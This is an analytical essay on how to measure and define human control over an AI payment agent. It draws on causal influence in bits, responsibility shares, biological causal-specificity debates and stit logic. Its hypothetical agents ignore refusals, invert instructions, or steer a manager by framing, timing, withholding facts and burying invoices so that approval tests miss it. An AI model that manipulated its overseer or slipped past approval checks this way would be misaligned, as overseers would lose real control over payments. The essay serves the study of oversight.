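If approval from either the manager or the deputy is enough for payment, a deputy who approves half the time lowers the manager's score as much as an agent that ignores half her refusals. In both cases her approval always leads to payment, her refusal leads to payment half the time, and her score is 0.31. If we know the deputy's answer each time, her score is 1 when he refuses, because her answer then determines whether the payment is made, and 0 when he approves, because the payment is made either way. Her average score is then 0.5.

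On the day when both people approved, neither had any influence over whether the agent paid, given what the other did. Together they had 0.81 bits of influence, because the agent would still have paid if either one had changed their answer, but not if both had. These numbers depend only on how the payment varies with the two answers, so they are unaffected by the dispute over what counts as a cause or by extra fields in the payment log.

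For the same reason, the numbers are the same for overdetermination and preemption. If the manager's approval arrives a second before the deputy's, only hers triggers the payment, but each of them still has 0 bits of influence over whether the agent pays. Identifying whose approval the agent acted on requires one of the definitions of actual cause.

The company still has to choose a row of the table. If it wants to know whether the manager could have stopped a particular payment, it should hold the deputy's answer fixed at what it was that day, which gives 0 bits. If it is designing an approval process and no one has answered yet, it makes more sense to average over the deputy's possible answers, but the company must then decide whether to take his answer into account.

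A measure that ignores the other person's answer can miss a person's influence entirely. For example, a staircase might have a light switch at each end, where flipping either one always changes the lamp. If the other switch is equally likely to be up or down and we don't know which, knowing the position of ours doesn't help us predict whether the lamp is on, so ours scores 0 bits. Once we know the position of the other switch, ours scores 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use a logic circuit of this type to argue against a measure with the same form as Griffiths and colleagues' when the background is left out.

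Their own measure treats each causal link as a wire. To find the strength of the link from the manager's answer to the payment, we cut the wire and feed the agent random answers that have the same overall frequencies as hers. The strength is the relative entropy between the original pattern of answers and payments and the pattern after the cut, which is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. With *X* for her answer, *Z* for the other direct causes and *Y* for the payment, it is

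$$\sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}$$

They compare the cut to an experiment that hands out vaccine doses at random, in the same number as people have asked for. In an office, one could shuffle the manager's answers among the invoices. For the supplier who sometimes bills twice, the shuffle would often produce the wrong payment, and the manager's answer has a strength of 1 bit even though there is no association in the records. If the deputy approves at random, independently of the manager, the strength of the manager's link is 0.5 bits.

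Such scores can't be treated as shares of the total, because they don't add up to it. The two people score 0.31 bits each, which adds up to 0.62, less than the 0.81 bits they have together. Their link strengths of 0.5 bits each add up to 1, which is more. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that link strength satisfies all the conditions Janzing and colleagues set for it but does not measure how much each cause contributed, and that they never intended it to. Because the manager and the deputy have identical powers, we could give each of them half of the 0.81 bits. An equal split would be harder to defend if one of them could also cancel invoices.

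Testing one person at a time can miss the influence of a group. Suppose head office sends its decision on a payment to three clerks, each clerk passes it on to the agent, and the agent follows the majority. If we cut the link from one clerk to the agent, the other two still agree and the payment doesn't change, so each link has a strength of zero. If we cut all three, the payment no longer depends on head office's decision, and the three links together have a strength of 1 bit if head office approves half the time. Janzing and colleagues take this case from error-correcting codes, which repeat a message so that an error in one copy doesn't change the result.

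### How much does the person add to the automation?

A different measure starts from the automation and asks what the person adds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of causal responsibility for an action *Z* as

$$\text{share} = \frac{H(Z \mid \text{automation})}{H(Z)}$$

where "automation" stands for everything the automated part of the system detected, concluded and recommended. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains when we know all of that. If the automation settles the action, the share is 0, and if the action is independent of the automation, the share is 1.

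Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who can engage or abort. The operator and the system each have a sensitivity, which measures how well they can tell targets from non-targets. An ideally rational operator relies more on a system that is more sensitive than she is. If she and the system's designers agree about how bad each kind of error is, her share falls below 20% once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero once it is three times as sensitive. If they disagree strongly, her share rises, because the system's recommendations suit her less well. Leaving aside questions of timing, her share is the same whether the system needs her authorisation to fire or fires unless she aborts. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and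 futile".

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes two laboratory experiments that tested the model. Students played quality inspectors who had to accept or reject items, shown as rectangles on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones. A red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified each item. In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a strong aid and a weak one. Half of the students judged poorly without help because the lengths of their intact and defective items overlapped so much.

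| Student's own judgement | Automated aid | Share predicted for an ideal judge | Average measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | 69% | 77% |
| weak | strong | 12% | 46% |
| strong | weak | 87% | 85% |
| strong | strong | 47% | 60% |

The second experiment repeated the strong-aid case with 30 weak judges. The measured share was 43%, whereas the model had predicted 12%. The same students also used an equally sensitive aid that was much more likely to classify items as defective. The model predicted that they would rely on this aid far less, with a share of 73%, and the measured share was 85%. Across all six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. The model therefore ranks the conditions well, but a correlation can be that high even when some predictions are far off, as they were for weak judges with a strong aid.

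A larger human share does not guarantee better decisions. Those students had a larger share than is optimal in the model because they overestimated their own ability. Even with the aid, they distinguished intact from defective items less well than the aid did alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

In these experiments, the students' clicks always determined whether an item was accepted, so a tester who took over the mouse could have accepted or rejected any item. By the measure of Griffiths and colleagues, each student therefore had a full bit of influence, even in the condition where an ideal judge's share would be 12%. Their measure reflects what a person's answer can change, whereas the share measures how far the results depart from what one would expect from the automation alone.

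The difference is clearest if the agent's recommendations, and any answers the manager works out for herself, divide evenly among the four actions:

| Agent | How the manager answers | Association in the records | Influence under intervention | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | independently of the recommendation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Instructed | copies the recommendation | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |
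| Indifferent | independently of the recommendation | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Indifferent | copies the recommendation | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

In the second row, the manager could have had any of the four actions but added nothing of her own. A company would want to know both facts. The 0% share doesn't show that she was careless, because a manager who checks every invoice thoroughly and always reaches the same conclusion as a very accurate agent gets the same score as one who copies it.

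The share can also overstate a person's influence. The model assumes that the system has no internal noise, so any variation the automation doesn't explain must come from the person. Agents built on language models often break this assumption. Suppose the gated agent that ignores one refusal in five recommends payment every time, and the manager refuses half the time. The recommendation never varies, so it explains none of the variation in payment, and the manager's share is 100%. But 0.36 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about payment come from the agent's unreliability, which she doesn't control.

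In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer acknowledge that no one can calculate the share for a single past event, because the probabilities can't be determined from a record of one event. They propose two other measures for such events. One compares the person's conclusions with those that would have been supported by the automation's information alone or by the person's own information alone. The other rates how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew. Both seem more useful for deciding whether to blame someone than whether they were in control.

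A measure based on interventions works for a single payment if the company can restore the agent to its state just before the manager answered. A tester can then enter each of the other answers and see what the agent does, repeating each one many times if the agent's responses vary.

### What bits leave out

A score in bits does not depend on which answer leads to which action, so an agent that does the reverse of what it is told can get the maximum score. The score also combines properties that philosophers have reason to separate. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat argues that "specificity" refers to at least two concepts and that attempts to formalise it have mostly captured only one. For the other, he proposes a measure based on variation of information, which adds the uncertainty about the action given the answer to the uncertainty about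 the answer given the action. The total is zero when answers and actions match one to one. This is true of both the gated agent with two answers and the instructed agent with four, although the manager has 1 bit of influence over the first and 2 bits over the second.

If the manager can give the gated agent any of the four instructions, the total rises to 1.19 bits, because someone who sees the agent wait can't tell which of the three refusals she chose. That uncertainty does not reduce her control.

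Bits also don't show who composed the action that the manager approved. Suppose the gated agent draws up one of *n* different payments at random, and she approves half of them. Her answer has 1 bit of influence over what happens, whatever *n* is, and the agent's choice of payment has ½ log₂ *n* bits. The agent's choice therefore has 0.5 bits of influence with two possible payments and 2 bits with sixteen. It equals her 1 bit at four, which is why the dial on Calcott's radio became more specific than the switch only when there were more than four stations. But the agent draws up the payment and the manager approves or rejects it, however many possible payments there are.

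The most serious omission is the stakes. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the actions, so a choice between two bank accounts counts for as much as a choice between paying a fraudster and not paying. A manager who can choose which of two accounts the money comes from, and whether it leaves today or on Friday, has 2 bits of influence over a payment she can't stop. With the gated agent she has only 1 bit, but she can stop the payment. Douer and Meyer's share has the same limitation. The stakes enter their model only by affecting how readily the person and the automation classify something as a target. Once the probabilities of those classifications are known, the share is the same whether an error wastes ammunition or kills a civilian.

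Suppose that one invoice in five is large. One gated agent ignores a random fifth of the manager's refusals. Another ignores every refusal on a large invoice and obeys the rest. If the tester doesn't record invoice size, both agents score 0.61 bits. If the tester does, the first agent still scores 0.61, but the second scores 0.8, because the manager has 1 bit of influence over each small invoice and none over the large ones. The more careful test therefore gives the second agent a better score, even though no one can stop it from making a large payment.

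## Which changes in what the person says should count?

Lewis's definition of influence and the scores in bits both depend on which alternatives to the person's actual words we consider. The scores also depend on how much weight we give each alternative. If a manager approves nearly everything, these choices can move her score from the maximum to almost zero.

### The fielder and the wall

Lewis limited his list to "not-too-distant" alterations of the cause, but he gave no rule for measuring the distance. *Causation as Influence* ends with a case in which the answer depends on that distance. A fielder catches a ball that was heading toward a high, thick wall with a window behind it, and the question is whether the catch kept the window from breaking.

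The catch affected whether there was a ball in the space just beyond the fielder's hand. But most balls in that space would have hit the wall. Only a ball that could clear the wall or go through it would have endangered the window. We should conclude that the catch protected the window if we take the possibility of such a ball seriously, and that it didn't if we don't. Lewis thinks we may be inclined to either conclusion. He credits John Collins with suggesting that our answer depends on how far-fetched we find the idea of the ball getting past the wall.

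Suppose the manager refuses an invoice from a fraudster, and the company's bank also screens payments for fraud. Her refusal protected the company's money only if the payment could have got past the bank. The company can find out how often the screening fails instead of relying on intuition, and if the bank misses one fraudulent payment in fifty, her refusals matter.

Similarity is a poor guide to which of the manager's own answers belong on the list. "Pay in full, please" is much closer to "pay in full" than "cancel" is, but an approval step is meant to find out whether she approves the payment, not how politely she answers.

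Woodward dropped Lewis's restriction. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, thinks Woodward may have lost something valuable. Weber uses an example from Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe to show why some alternatives are more relevant than others. A student fails a test after staying up late drinking. She would not have failed if she had gone to bed, or if a lion had eaten her teacher. The lion isn't worth considering, because thinking about it won't help her do better next time. Hitchcock and Knobe add that norms also guide which alternatives we consider. If a professor takes a pen reserved for the administrators and the pens run out, we cite what she did as the cause, since she is the one who should have acted differently.

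### What varied and what could have varied

One option is to count only differences that actually occurred. *Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters, 2007) distinguishes actual from potential difference makers to explain why biologists single out some causes and treat others as background. A cause is an actual difference maker in a population if the effect varies across that population and variation in the cause accounts for at least part of that variation. If a cause accounts for none of the variation, but changing it would change the effect, it is only a potential difference maker.

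For the manager, the population might be last month's invoices. Suppose the gated agent planned to pay some in full and others by half, and she approved them all. The agent's actions then varied only with its plan, so the plan was an actual difference maker and her answer was a potential one. If she had refused even one payment, her answer would have been an actual difference maker too. The result also depends on which invoices we include, since a manager who refused nothing in March may have refused six in April.

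This dependence limits what the distinction can prove. In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, Northcott (2009) accepts that researchers may sometimes be justified in focusing on genes, but denies that Waters's framework defeats the view that all the causes of a trait are on a par. Similarly, the agent's plans varied in March and the manager's answers didn't, but this difference in one month doesn't show that she had less power to change what happened.

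Weber gives a biological example similar to the manager who always approves. The cells that develop into red blood cells make only one protein, haemoglobin, so variation in their genetic messages explains no variation in their proteins. Yet it seems natural to say that the messages do the same job there as in any other cell. Weber suggests that Waters could reply that if every cell were like this, no one would think genes had a special role. This reply has some force for approvals too, because if no manager anywhere had ever refused a payment, we would have little reason to call approval a safeguard.

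Weber's solution is to count only the possible variation that "biologically normal" interventions could produce. Such an intervention makes a change that natural processes could also make and that the organism can survive. A small mutation in a gene usually qualifies. His main example of a change that doesn't qualify is swapping transfer RNAs, the molecules that match each three-letter word of a genetic message to a building block of the protein. An experimenter who could swap these molecules after every step in building a protein could make any protein from any message, and would have as much control over the result as by rewriting the gene. But nothing in a living cell does this, and a lasting swap would spoil the cell's other proteins and kill the cell.

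Weber's two conditions work rather well for approvals. If the manager refuses a payment because she notices a duplicate invoice, her refusal satisfies both. Typing a forty-character cancellation code that no one has told her about fails the first, because nothing in the normal course of business would lead her to type it. Unplugging the payment server fails the second, because it also stops every payment she wanted.

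The first condition depends on the manager as well as the software. If she stopped reading the requests long ago, refusing a bad payment is no longer something she might normally do, even if her "refuse" button works perfectly.

Weber recognises that normality is hard to define, and in *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity about Genetic Causes* he tries a measure with degrees. The easier the series of edits that turns one genome into another, the more accessible the second is from the first. Answers also differ in how much effort they take. Refusing an invoice may take one click in one system, and a written justification and a telephone call to head office in another. A simple list of possible answers treats the two systems as equal, because both allow a refusal.

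### Using the same rule for the agent

Counting possible variation instead of only actual variation can reverse which of two causes ranks as more influential. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, discusses a fruit-fly gene whose RNA copy the cell can cut and rejoin in 38,016 ways, each of which can lead to a different protein. *Measuring Causal Specificity* assigns this cutting and rejoining 15.2 bits of influence over the protein and assigns the DNA none, because all nerve cells in a fly's brain have the same DNA sequence. Weber objects that mutations could easily have made the DNA different. For a protein of average length, he calculates that allowing just two changes to its building blocks gives the DNA about 24.4 bits.

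A comparison of the manager with her agent can reverse in the same way. Suppose the gated agent planned to pay every invoice in full last month, and the manager refused one in twenty. On the variation that occurred, her answers have 0.29 bits of influence over what the agent did, and its plans have none, because they never varied. Now suppose that the agent could have planned any of the four actions and she could have given either answer, all equally often. If the score for each takes the other into account, the plan has 1 bit and her answer has 0.75. (Her answer makes no difference when the plan is to wait.)

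Using one approach for the manager and the other for the agent would make the comparison unfair. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* argues that a comparison should apply one account of relevance to every candidate, and notes that we can't use a number to decide which account is right. A vendor could make the manager look powerful by counting everything she might have said but only what the agent usually plans. A critic could make her look weak by doing the reverse.

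### The manager who rarely refuses

Suppose a manager uses a gated agent that always obeys her, and every request is a plan to pay in full. Her answer determines what happens, so her score is the entropy of her answers. The table gives this score for several approval rates, calculated first from the answers she actually gives and then as if both answers were equally likely.

| Share of requests she approves | Score from her actual answers | Score with both answers equally likely |
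|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the person approves 95% of the time, each refusal carries 4.3 bits of surprise and each approval only 0.07. Because refusals are rare, the average is 0.29 bits per decision.

A low score from her actual answers has at least two explanations. She may approve whatever appears on the screen, or the agent may have become good enough to propose only payments she wants. An approval rate of 99% is reassuring if only 1% of requests are bad, but alarming if 10% are, because she must then be approving most of the bad ones.

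The score from actual answers would also be a strange target for a company. As the agent improves, the manager has less to refuse, so her score falls. She could maximize it by deciding every invoice with a coin toss, which would badly harm the suppliers. The score measures how far the month's payments varied with her decisions, but it doesn't show what would happen to a bad payment.

Treating both answers as equally likely avoids these problems by ignoring how she behaves. The 1 bit in the last column measures only the button's effect, so it would be the same if the company replaced her with someone who always approves.

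### A flawed request

A tester can check whether the manager is a rubber stamp by putting a flaw in a request the manager would otherwise have good reason to approve, such as changing the supplier's bank details or billing the same order twice. If the manager normally approves everything because she reads the agent's proposals and they are always what she wants, she will refuse the flawed version, whereas a rubber stamp will approve it.

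Her control over bad payments depends on how the quality of the request affects her answer and how her answer affects what the agent does. The approval-field test in the previous section examined only the second effect. The next table adds the first, for tests in which half the requests are flawed. An ideal manager refuses those and approves the rest.

| Manager | Agent | From flaw to answer | From answer to action | From flaw to action |
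|---|---|---|---|---|
| catches every flaw | gated | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| approves everything | gated | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| catches every flaw | indifferent | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| misses one flaw in five | gated, but ignores one refusal in five | 0.61 bits | 0.61 bits | 0.43 bits |

The manager in the second row and the agent in the third produce the same payments, but a company with a rubber stamp needs to change the manager's workload or replace her, while one with an indifferent agent needs new software. In the last row, both links are fairly good, but only 64% of the flawed payments are stopped.

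Flaws in a request can influence the manager's answer, and her answer can influence the payment, without the flaws influencing the payment. Suppose the manager reads only the large invoices and catches every flaw in them, and the agent obeys her refusals only on small ones. A tester who mixes large and small invoices will find some influence at each step. But every flawed payment still goes through, because she approves the small ones and the agent ignores her refusals on the large ones. The flaws have only stepwise influence over the payments, so the tester has to follow flawed requests through to payment.

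The fielder's problem also applies to the choice of flaws. A payment to an obviously fake recipient is too easy to catch, and a forgery that would deceive detectives is too hard. Weber's idea suggests using the kinds of mistakes and frauds that companies like this one actually encounter. The frequency of flaws matters too, because a manager who knows that half of today's requests are flawed will read them more carefully than she does in a month when only one is.

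### When the agent writes the request

So far, the tester has changed the requests and the agent has only passed them on. In practice, the agent usually writes the requests, which gives it several ways to affect the answer without disobeying anyone.

- It can frame the request. "Avoid a late fee by approving this payment" and "Pay a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday" may both be true of the same invoice.
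- It can choose when to ask. A request that arrives just before the manager leaves for the weekend may get less attention than one that arrives on a quiet morning.
- It can withhold facts, such as the change of bank details or the existence of a cheaper supplier.

Suppose the manager always approves a certain invoice if the agent's request mentions the late fee and always refuses if it mentions the bank details. The agent obeys her answer, so it can get the invoice paid by mentioning the late fee. If a tester enters "approve" and "refuse" equally often in the approval field, her measured influence over the payment is 1 bit. But if the tester lets her answer for herself and makes the agent use each wording equally often, the choice of wording also has 1 bit of influence over the payment.

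The approval-field test misses this because it removes the agent's influence over the manager's answer. That was an advantage when she merely copied the agent's plan, but it also removes the effect of any manipulation. Her score stays at 1 bit however skilfully the agent steers her, because the test doesn't use the answer she would actually give.

The flawed-request test has a similar limitation if the tester puts the flaw in the finished request. It then shows how the manager responds to the facts in front of her, but not whether the agent would have included them. To test that too, the tester must change the supplier's invoice before the agent sees it. But an honest agent may notice the flaw and decline to propose the payment. The chain from flaw to action then scores well even though the manager did nothing to stop the payment. Running the test again with her answer fixed at "approve"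 shows how much of the protection comes from the agent.

### Starting from what she wants

A natural fix is to intervene on the manager's wishes and let everything after them run as usual. If the agent is steering her, changing her wishes should have less effect on what it does.

Suppose head office chooses at random whether to tell the manager to pay a certain supplier or to hold all its invoices, and keeps the message from the agent. One gated agent sends her a plain request with the supplier's name at the top. Another hides the invoice in a batch of forty marked "routine", which she approves whichever message she received. If a tester sets the approval field directly, both agents score 1 bit, because a "no" would stop either payment. If the tester instead varies what the manager wants, the first agent scores 1 bit and the second scores 0.

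The tester can instead change what the manager knows, for example by telling her directly that the supplier's bank details have changed. If she would have approved without the message but refuses with it, the missing fact affected her decision. But this removes the agent's influence over what she knows, just as entering an answer removes its influence over what she says. A high score therefore shows what a well-informed manager could do, but not whether the agent keeps her well informed.

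Wishes are also much harder to set than answers. The company can easily type "no" in a field, but it can't change what a manager wants without changing anything else about her. A message from head office meant to change her wish may also make her suspicious of the supplier or more careful all day. The company also can't restore her to her earlier state and try again, as it might with the agent, because she remembers the first attempt. The test therefore needs many invoices or many managers, and it yields an average, which can't show whether she controlled a particular payment.

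A poor result doesn't prove manipulation, either. She may have approved the batch because she was tired, and she might have missed the supplier's name on a plain request too. As a control, a simple program could present the same invoices in a fixed format. If her wishes affect the outcome with the fixed format but not with the agent's requests, the way the agent asks is probably the cause.

It is also unclear how far back in the causes of a person's wishes a tester should intervene. An agent that praises a supplier in every weekly report may, by the end of the year, have changed what the manager wants. Setting her wishes from outside removes this influence along with the rest, so the agent again gets a good score. The tester could intervene on whatever shaped her wishes, but the agent may have influenced that too. Some of the agent's influence is also welcome. If it truthfully tells her that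 a discount ends on Friday and she decides to pay early, it has shaped her answer by doing its job, but a causal score can't distinguish this from tricking her.

Finally, someone must choose which wishes the test covers. Hitchcock and Knobe's point about norms applies here, because the manager might want to pay her brother for work he never did. An agent that helped her do this would be more responsive to her wishes, but the company wouldn't want it to help.

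Given these difficulties, the company may be tempted to test only the approval field, where tests are easy to run and it already keeps records. *Causal selection in context* argues that what scientists try to explain depends partly on which causes their methods can find. Similarly, a company that measures the manager's answers because it can measure them could come to think that her answers are all it wanted to protect.

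However, testing whether an agent responds to what a person wants can't replace testing whether it responds to her answers. An agent that ignores the approval field but works out what the manager wants from her email could pass the first test, even though her answer has no effect on what it does.

| Agent | Test that sets her answer | Test that sets her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Gated, with plain requests | 1 bit | 1 bit |
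| Gated, hides the invoice in a batch | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Indifferent | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Ignores her answer and guesses her wishes correctly | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The manager gets what she wants from the last agent as long as it guesses correctly. If it guesses wrong and she answers "refuse", it will pay anyway.

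## What must be added to influence to make it control?

An agent can respond to everything the manager says and still never do what she asks. Suppose a contrary agent follows a fixed rule that pairs each instruction with some other action:

| The manager's instruction | Instructed agent | Contrary agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay in full" | pays in full | cancels |
| "Pay half" | pays half | waits |
| "Wait" | waits | pays half |
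| "Cancel" | cancels | pays in full |

Each instruction leads to one action, and no two lead to the same one. A tester who enters the four instructions equally often will therefore find 2 bits of influence, as with the instructed agent. The contrary agent also satisfies Lewis's definition of influence and Woodward's conditions for a specific cause. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) says that calling a system controllable presumably means that the overseer's instructions "exert some causal effect" on its actions. The contrary agent fits that description too, though Carey then proposes much stricter conditions.

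Testing the manager's wishes instead of her answers doesn't expose the problem. If head office varies what she wants and she asks for it plainly, the agent's action still varies with her wish, and the score is again 2 bits. The tester also has to record how often the agent does what she asked.

| Agent | Influence of the instruction | How often it does what she asked |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 2 bits | always |
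| Contrary | 2 bits | never |
| Picks at random from the three actions she didn't ask for | 0.42 bits | never |
| Picks at random from all four actions | 0 bits | a quarter of the time |

If she asks the third agent to pay in full, it is certain not to. This gives her a kind of veto, but she can't choose which of the other three actions it takes.

### Who can steer a contrary agent?

A manager who knows the contrary agent's rule can make it take any of the four actions. To cancel an invoice, she types "pay in full". A manager who doesn't know the rule types "cancel" when she spots a fraudulent invoice, and her message makes the agent pay the fraudster.

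She could work out the rule. If she knows only that the agent follows a fixed rule, never obeys and never responds to two instructions with the same action, there are nine possible rules, and she can always identify the right one in two trials. She gives any instruction, sees what the agent does, and asks for that action next. But unless the company lets her practise, the agent will do the wrong thing to a real invoice in each trial.

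Logicians distinguish the positions of these two managers. In stit logic, short for "sees to it that", the formula

$$\Diamond\,[\text{stit}]_m\ \text{cancelled}$$

means that the manager, *m*, could see to it that the invoice is cancelled. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) calls this a causal ability, which ignores what the person is aware of or intends. Both managers have it. Only the informed manager has the corresponding epistemic ability. On a proposal by Horty and Pacuit, this requires a type of action that she knows will guarantee the result, such as typing "pay in full".

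The same distinction explains why a secret cancellation code gives the manager no useful control. It also fits Pettit's requirement that people know about their power. If control requires epistemic ability, whether someone has control depends on the particular person and agent, so the company can't establish it by testing the software alone.

Her knowledge can also go out of date. If the vendor repairs the agent overnight, the informed manager will type "pay in full" the next morning to stop a fraudulent invoice, and the agent will pay it. An agent that does what its instructions ordinarily mean is safer partly because people don't need special knowledge to use it.

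### Too much sensitivity

Influence can also come from features of a message that the manager never meant to matter. Suppose an agent has four possible actions, in this order: pay in full, pay half, wait and cancel. It obeys any instruction typed without a full stop. If there is a full stop, it takes the next action on the list instead, returning to the first after the last. So "Pay in full" gets a full payment and "Pay in full." gets half.

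If a tester tries all four instructions with and without a full stop, each of the eight messages has a definite result and the score is 2 bits. Yet the agent does what the manager asked only half the time. Information theory lets us divide the score into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(\text{message};\text{action})}_{2\text{ bits}} = \underbrace{I(\text{instruction};\text{action})}_{1\text{ bit}} + \underbrace{I(\text{full stop};\text{action}\mid\text{instruction})}_{1\text{ bit}}$$

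The last term is the full stop's influence once we know the instruction, and the manager would want it to be zero.

Lewis faced a related objection about the distant planet and the full stomach, and replied that we may ignore negligible differences. His reply works if the full stop only delays the payment by a millisecond. A score in bits handles that case worse, because the full stop would count as a whole bit of influence if the log recorded the time precisely enough.

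The reply fails when the full stop halves the payment, because the difference is then too large to neglect. Lewis also suggests that a difference may be small compared with the one the real cause makes, but this fails too, since the full stop can change the action as much as the instruction can. *Causation as Influence* would count Billy's throw as a joint cause if it made roughly as much difference to the shattering as Suzy's. That seems right for the full stop as well, because it did help to cause the half payment. But a theory that separates causes from non-causes by the size of the difference they make can't show that the full stop should have made no difference.

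The company also cannot forbid all sensitivity to punctuation, because "Don't pay half" and "Don't. Pay half" are different instructions. A tester has to judge whether the manager would have meant something different by the altered message, which is a question about her and her language. Experiments that reword requests without changing their meaning rely on this judgement.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test of what an agent has reason to respond to. A variable has a "response incentive" if, under every policy that best achieves the agent's goal, some intervention on the variable would change the decision. In the paper's example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. She has an incentive to respond to the number of graduate students in the class. She has no incentive to respond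 to reviews of her latest paper, because they don't affect the test, or to students' future illnesses, because she can't know about them in advance.

An agent that responds to punctuation that doesn't change the meaning, like one that responds to the paper reviews, is making a mistake even by the standard of its own goal. But some responses are unwanted even though they would help the agent. Suppose small suppliers rarely complain about late payment, so an agent that aims to save money has an incentive to make them wait. The company may still want to forbid this. Carey and colleagues discuss a similar demand called counterfactual fairness, which requires that decisions not respond causally to protected attributes such as race or gender. We therefore can't always tell from the agent's task which influences are unwanted, and someone has to decide.

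### What does the overseer need?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective human oversight, one of which includes knowing how the agent responds. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person must have to do that.

| Condition | What the person needs | A manager who lacks it |
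|---|---|---|
| Causal power | the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world | uses the indifferent agent |
| Epistemic access | sufficient knowledge of the situation they are deciding about | doesn't know the contrary agent's rule |
| Self-control | the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through | is too exhausted to keep her mind on the requests |
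| Fitting intentions | intentions that suit the role | wants to pay her brother for work he never did |

Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. The indifferent agent's approval screen offers only pseudo-options. Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access includes knowing what effects a possible intervention will have, so a manager who wrongly believes that "cancel" will cancel the action doesn't meet it. Under this condition, knowledge can make up for a badly behaved agent only up to a point. A manager can learn to leave out full stops, but no one could keep two hundred such quirks in mind while checking invoices.

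Causal power, epistemic access and self-control all seem necessary for control, but fitting intentions do not. The manager who uses an obedient agent to pay her brother has full control of the payment, which is why the company should worry about her. Sterz and colleagues' analysis supports treating intentions separately, because they argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and that effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On their account, the manager is responsible for the payment, but her oversight is ineffective because she lacks fitting intentions.

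This account of responsibility need not conflict with Frankfurt's cases. A manager whose agent overwrites every refusal lacks the causal power to prevent the payment, so she isn't responsible for preventing it. She may still be to blame for knowingly approving a fraud.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but don't propose a way to measure it. The amount of causal power a person needs depends on the context. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone using a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems. In both examples, the person needs an action that would prevent the harm, but doesn't need fine-grained influence over the system.

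### Influence in a logic of action

The idea that control concerns particular outcomes is also central to *The ethics of controllability as influenceability* (Sartor and Lorini, 2021). The paper uses stit logic to analyse influence over the actions of others, including autonomous artificial agents, and then examines when that influence leads to control over whether positive and negative values are realised.

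The logic represents the future as a branching tree. At each moment, each agent has several choices, and each choice rules out some branches. An agent sees to it that something is true if its choice guarantees it, whatever the other agents choose. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* distinguishes this basic operator from a "deliberative" one, which adds that the result was not already inevitable. If □φ means that φ is inevitable, we can write the deliberative operator for the manager as

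$$[m\ \text{dstit}]\,\varphi \;=\; [m\ \text{stit}]\,\varphi \,\wedge\, \neg\Box\varphi$$

With *a* for the AI agent and X for "at the next moment", a simple formula for her influence over it is

$$[m\ \text{dstit}]\ \mathsf{X}\,[a\ \text{stit}]\,\varphi$$

In words, the manager sees to it that the agent will next see to it that φ, and this wasn't inevitable. The X ("next") is important because stit logic assumes that any combination of choices made at the same moment is possible. If the manager's choice could guarantee the agent's simultaneous choice, some combinations would be impossible, so influence over another agent has to take time.

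To get from influence to control, we can let φ be the realisation of a value. For the company, a positive value might be that honest suppliers get their money, and a negative value that a fraudster does. The manager then controls whether the negative value is realised if one thing she could say would lead the agent to pay the fraudster and another would lead it not to:

$$\Diamond[m\ \text{dstit}]\,\mathsf{X}\,[a\ \text{stit}]\,v \;\wedge\; \Diamond[m\ \text{dstit}]\,\mathsf{X}\,[a\ \text{stit}]\,\neg v$$

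Control also depends on values, because measuring influence in bits doesn't show how much a choice matters. A veto affects whether a fraudster gets paid, whereas a choice between two bank accounts may affect nothing the company cares about.

The formula still has two weaknesses as a test of control. It describes a causal ability, so the manager satisfies it even when she doesn't know the contrary agent's rule. Read strictly, it also requires a guarantee. If a gated agent ignores one refusal in a hundred, no choice the manager makes can guarantee that it won't pay, so by this test she has no influence over non-payment, even though her influence measured in bits is only slightly reduced. The logic therefore can't represent degrees of influence between a guarantee and nothing.

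Related work adds some of the missing conditions. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022), in *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, extend stit logic with operators for knowledge, belief, duty and intention to describe several kinds of responsibility. Knowledge and intention correspond roughly to two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Seeing-to-it-that* shows how to express social influence in a version of the logic for which a computer can feasibly check whether a formula holds in a given model. A company could use this kind of check to look for ways around the manager in a simple approval process, but only if the model describes the agent correctly.

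### Obedience, caution and vigilance

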